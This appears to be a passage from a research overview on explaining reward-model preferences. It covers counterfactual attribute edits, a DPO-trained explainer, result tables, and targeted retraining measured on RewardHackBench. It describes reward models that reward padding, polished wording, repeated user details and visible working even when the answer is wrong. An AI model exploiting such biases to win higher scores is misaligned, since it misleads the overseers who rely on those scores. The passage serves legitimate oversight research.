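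Counting the flips across many comparisons shows what a reward model is sensitive to. Of the three small reward models tested, the only one trained on a harmlessness dataset stood out for its sensitivity to harmful content on that dataset, so the method recovered a difference the researchers already knew about.

The edits can also show that two reward models made the same choice for different reasons. For a request about who owned a phone number, two models preferred a response that protected the owner's privacy. Edits to any of five attributes, including assertiveness and relevance, flipped the first model's choice, while only edits to sensitivity and informativeness flipped the second's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had the more trustworthy basis for its choice. An accuracy score would count both choices as correct, just as it counts a judge's correct verdict even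 when the reasoning behind it is unsound.

The second model also had faults. In another example, it scored a refusal to help with betting on dog fights higher when the refusal was disrespectful to the user. The team found similar behaviour in two larger models.

#### Training a model to find the reasons

A preset list of attributes can miss those its makers didn't think of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose reasons in its own words, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". The explainer is given two responses and the reward model's preference between them, and lists specific differences that might explain why one scored higher.

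Two edits then test each reason. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise the reward model's score for that response, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower the score. The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, then trains with DPO to prefer reasons that passed both tests over reasons that didn't.

He and colleagues tested three reasons for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows the share that passed both tests, using the best explainer for each reward model.

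| Reward model | Jiang and colleagues' method | GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 35.9% | 45.3% |

The explainer did better than GPT-4o on all three reward models because it was trained on the test results, but more than half of its reasons still failed at least one of the two tests. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% of reasons would pass both, so the preset attributes did no better than chance. These tests are a poor fit for the preset attributes, though, because GPT-4o had to pick three broad attributes for each pair, and editing a broad attribute can change many things at once.

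A reason can also pass both tests without explaining much, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. In one example, a user asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs. The higher-scoring response explains that it has none, and the other says it has four. One proposed reason is that the better response clarifies the context. Removing the clarification lowered that response's score by only 0.33, while the gap between the two responses was 6.73. Jiang and colleagues' flip test is stricter because a counterfactual edit has to close the whole gap.

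Still, the explanations can expose serious problems. In another example, the user asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One response works through several steps and gets 24, and the other just states 4. RM-Mistral scored the worked answer higher, at 4.8 against 2.4, and the explainer proposed the steps as a reason. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. An overseer can see from this that the reward model gives higher scores to visible working even when the answer is wrong. But the overseer has to check the maths separately, because none of the explainer's three reasons includes the fact that both answers are wrong.

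#### Using the explanations to retrain

He and colleagues also used the explainer to find biases worth correcting. They kept reasons that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, then had GPT-5.5 group and filter them. This identified six biases in RM-Mistral, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's own details. They then had GPT-4o add these features to rejected responses, much as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining, and mixed the new pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones.

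The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether such tricks mislead reward models. The middle column is a control that used the same amount of ordinary preference data.

| Reward model | Before retraining | Ordinary data | Targeted pairs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

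The targeted pairs helped, adding up to about three points, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement for each reward model. JudgeBench scores moved by less than two points, so the retraining had little effect on general accuracy.

The sixth bias on RM-Mistral's list is stating uncertainty in numbers. In the team's example, a response includes "roughly 80–90% confidence" in an estimate, with nothing to support the figure. Training on these pairs could teach a reward model to penalise well-founded ranges, which improve a response, as well as unsupported ones. The edit tests don't separate the two cases, because they measure what the reward model favours, not whether it should. An annotator's reason, such as "B makes up a confidence figure and A does not", would identify the actual fault.
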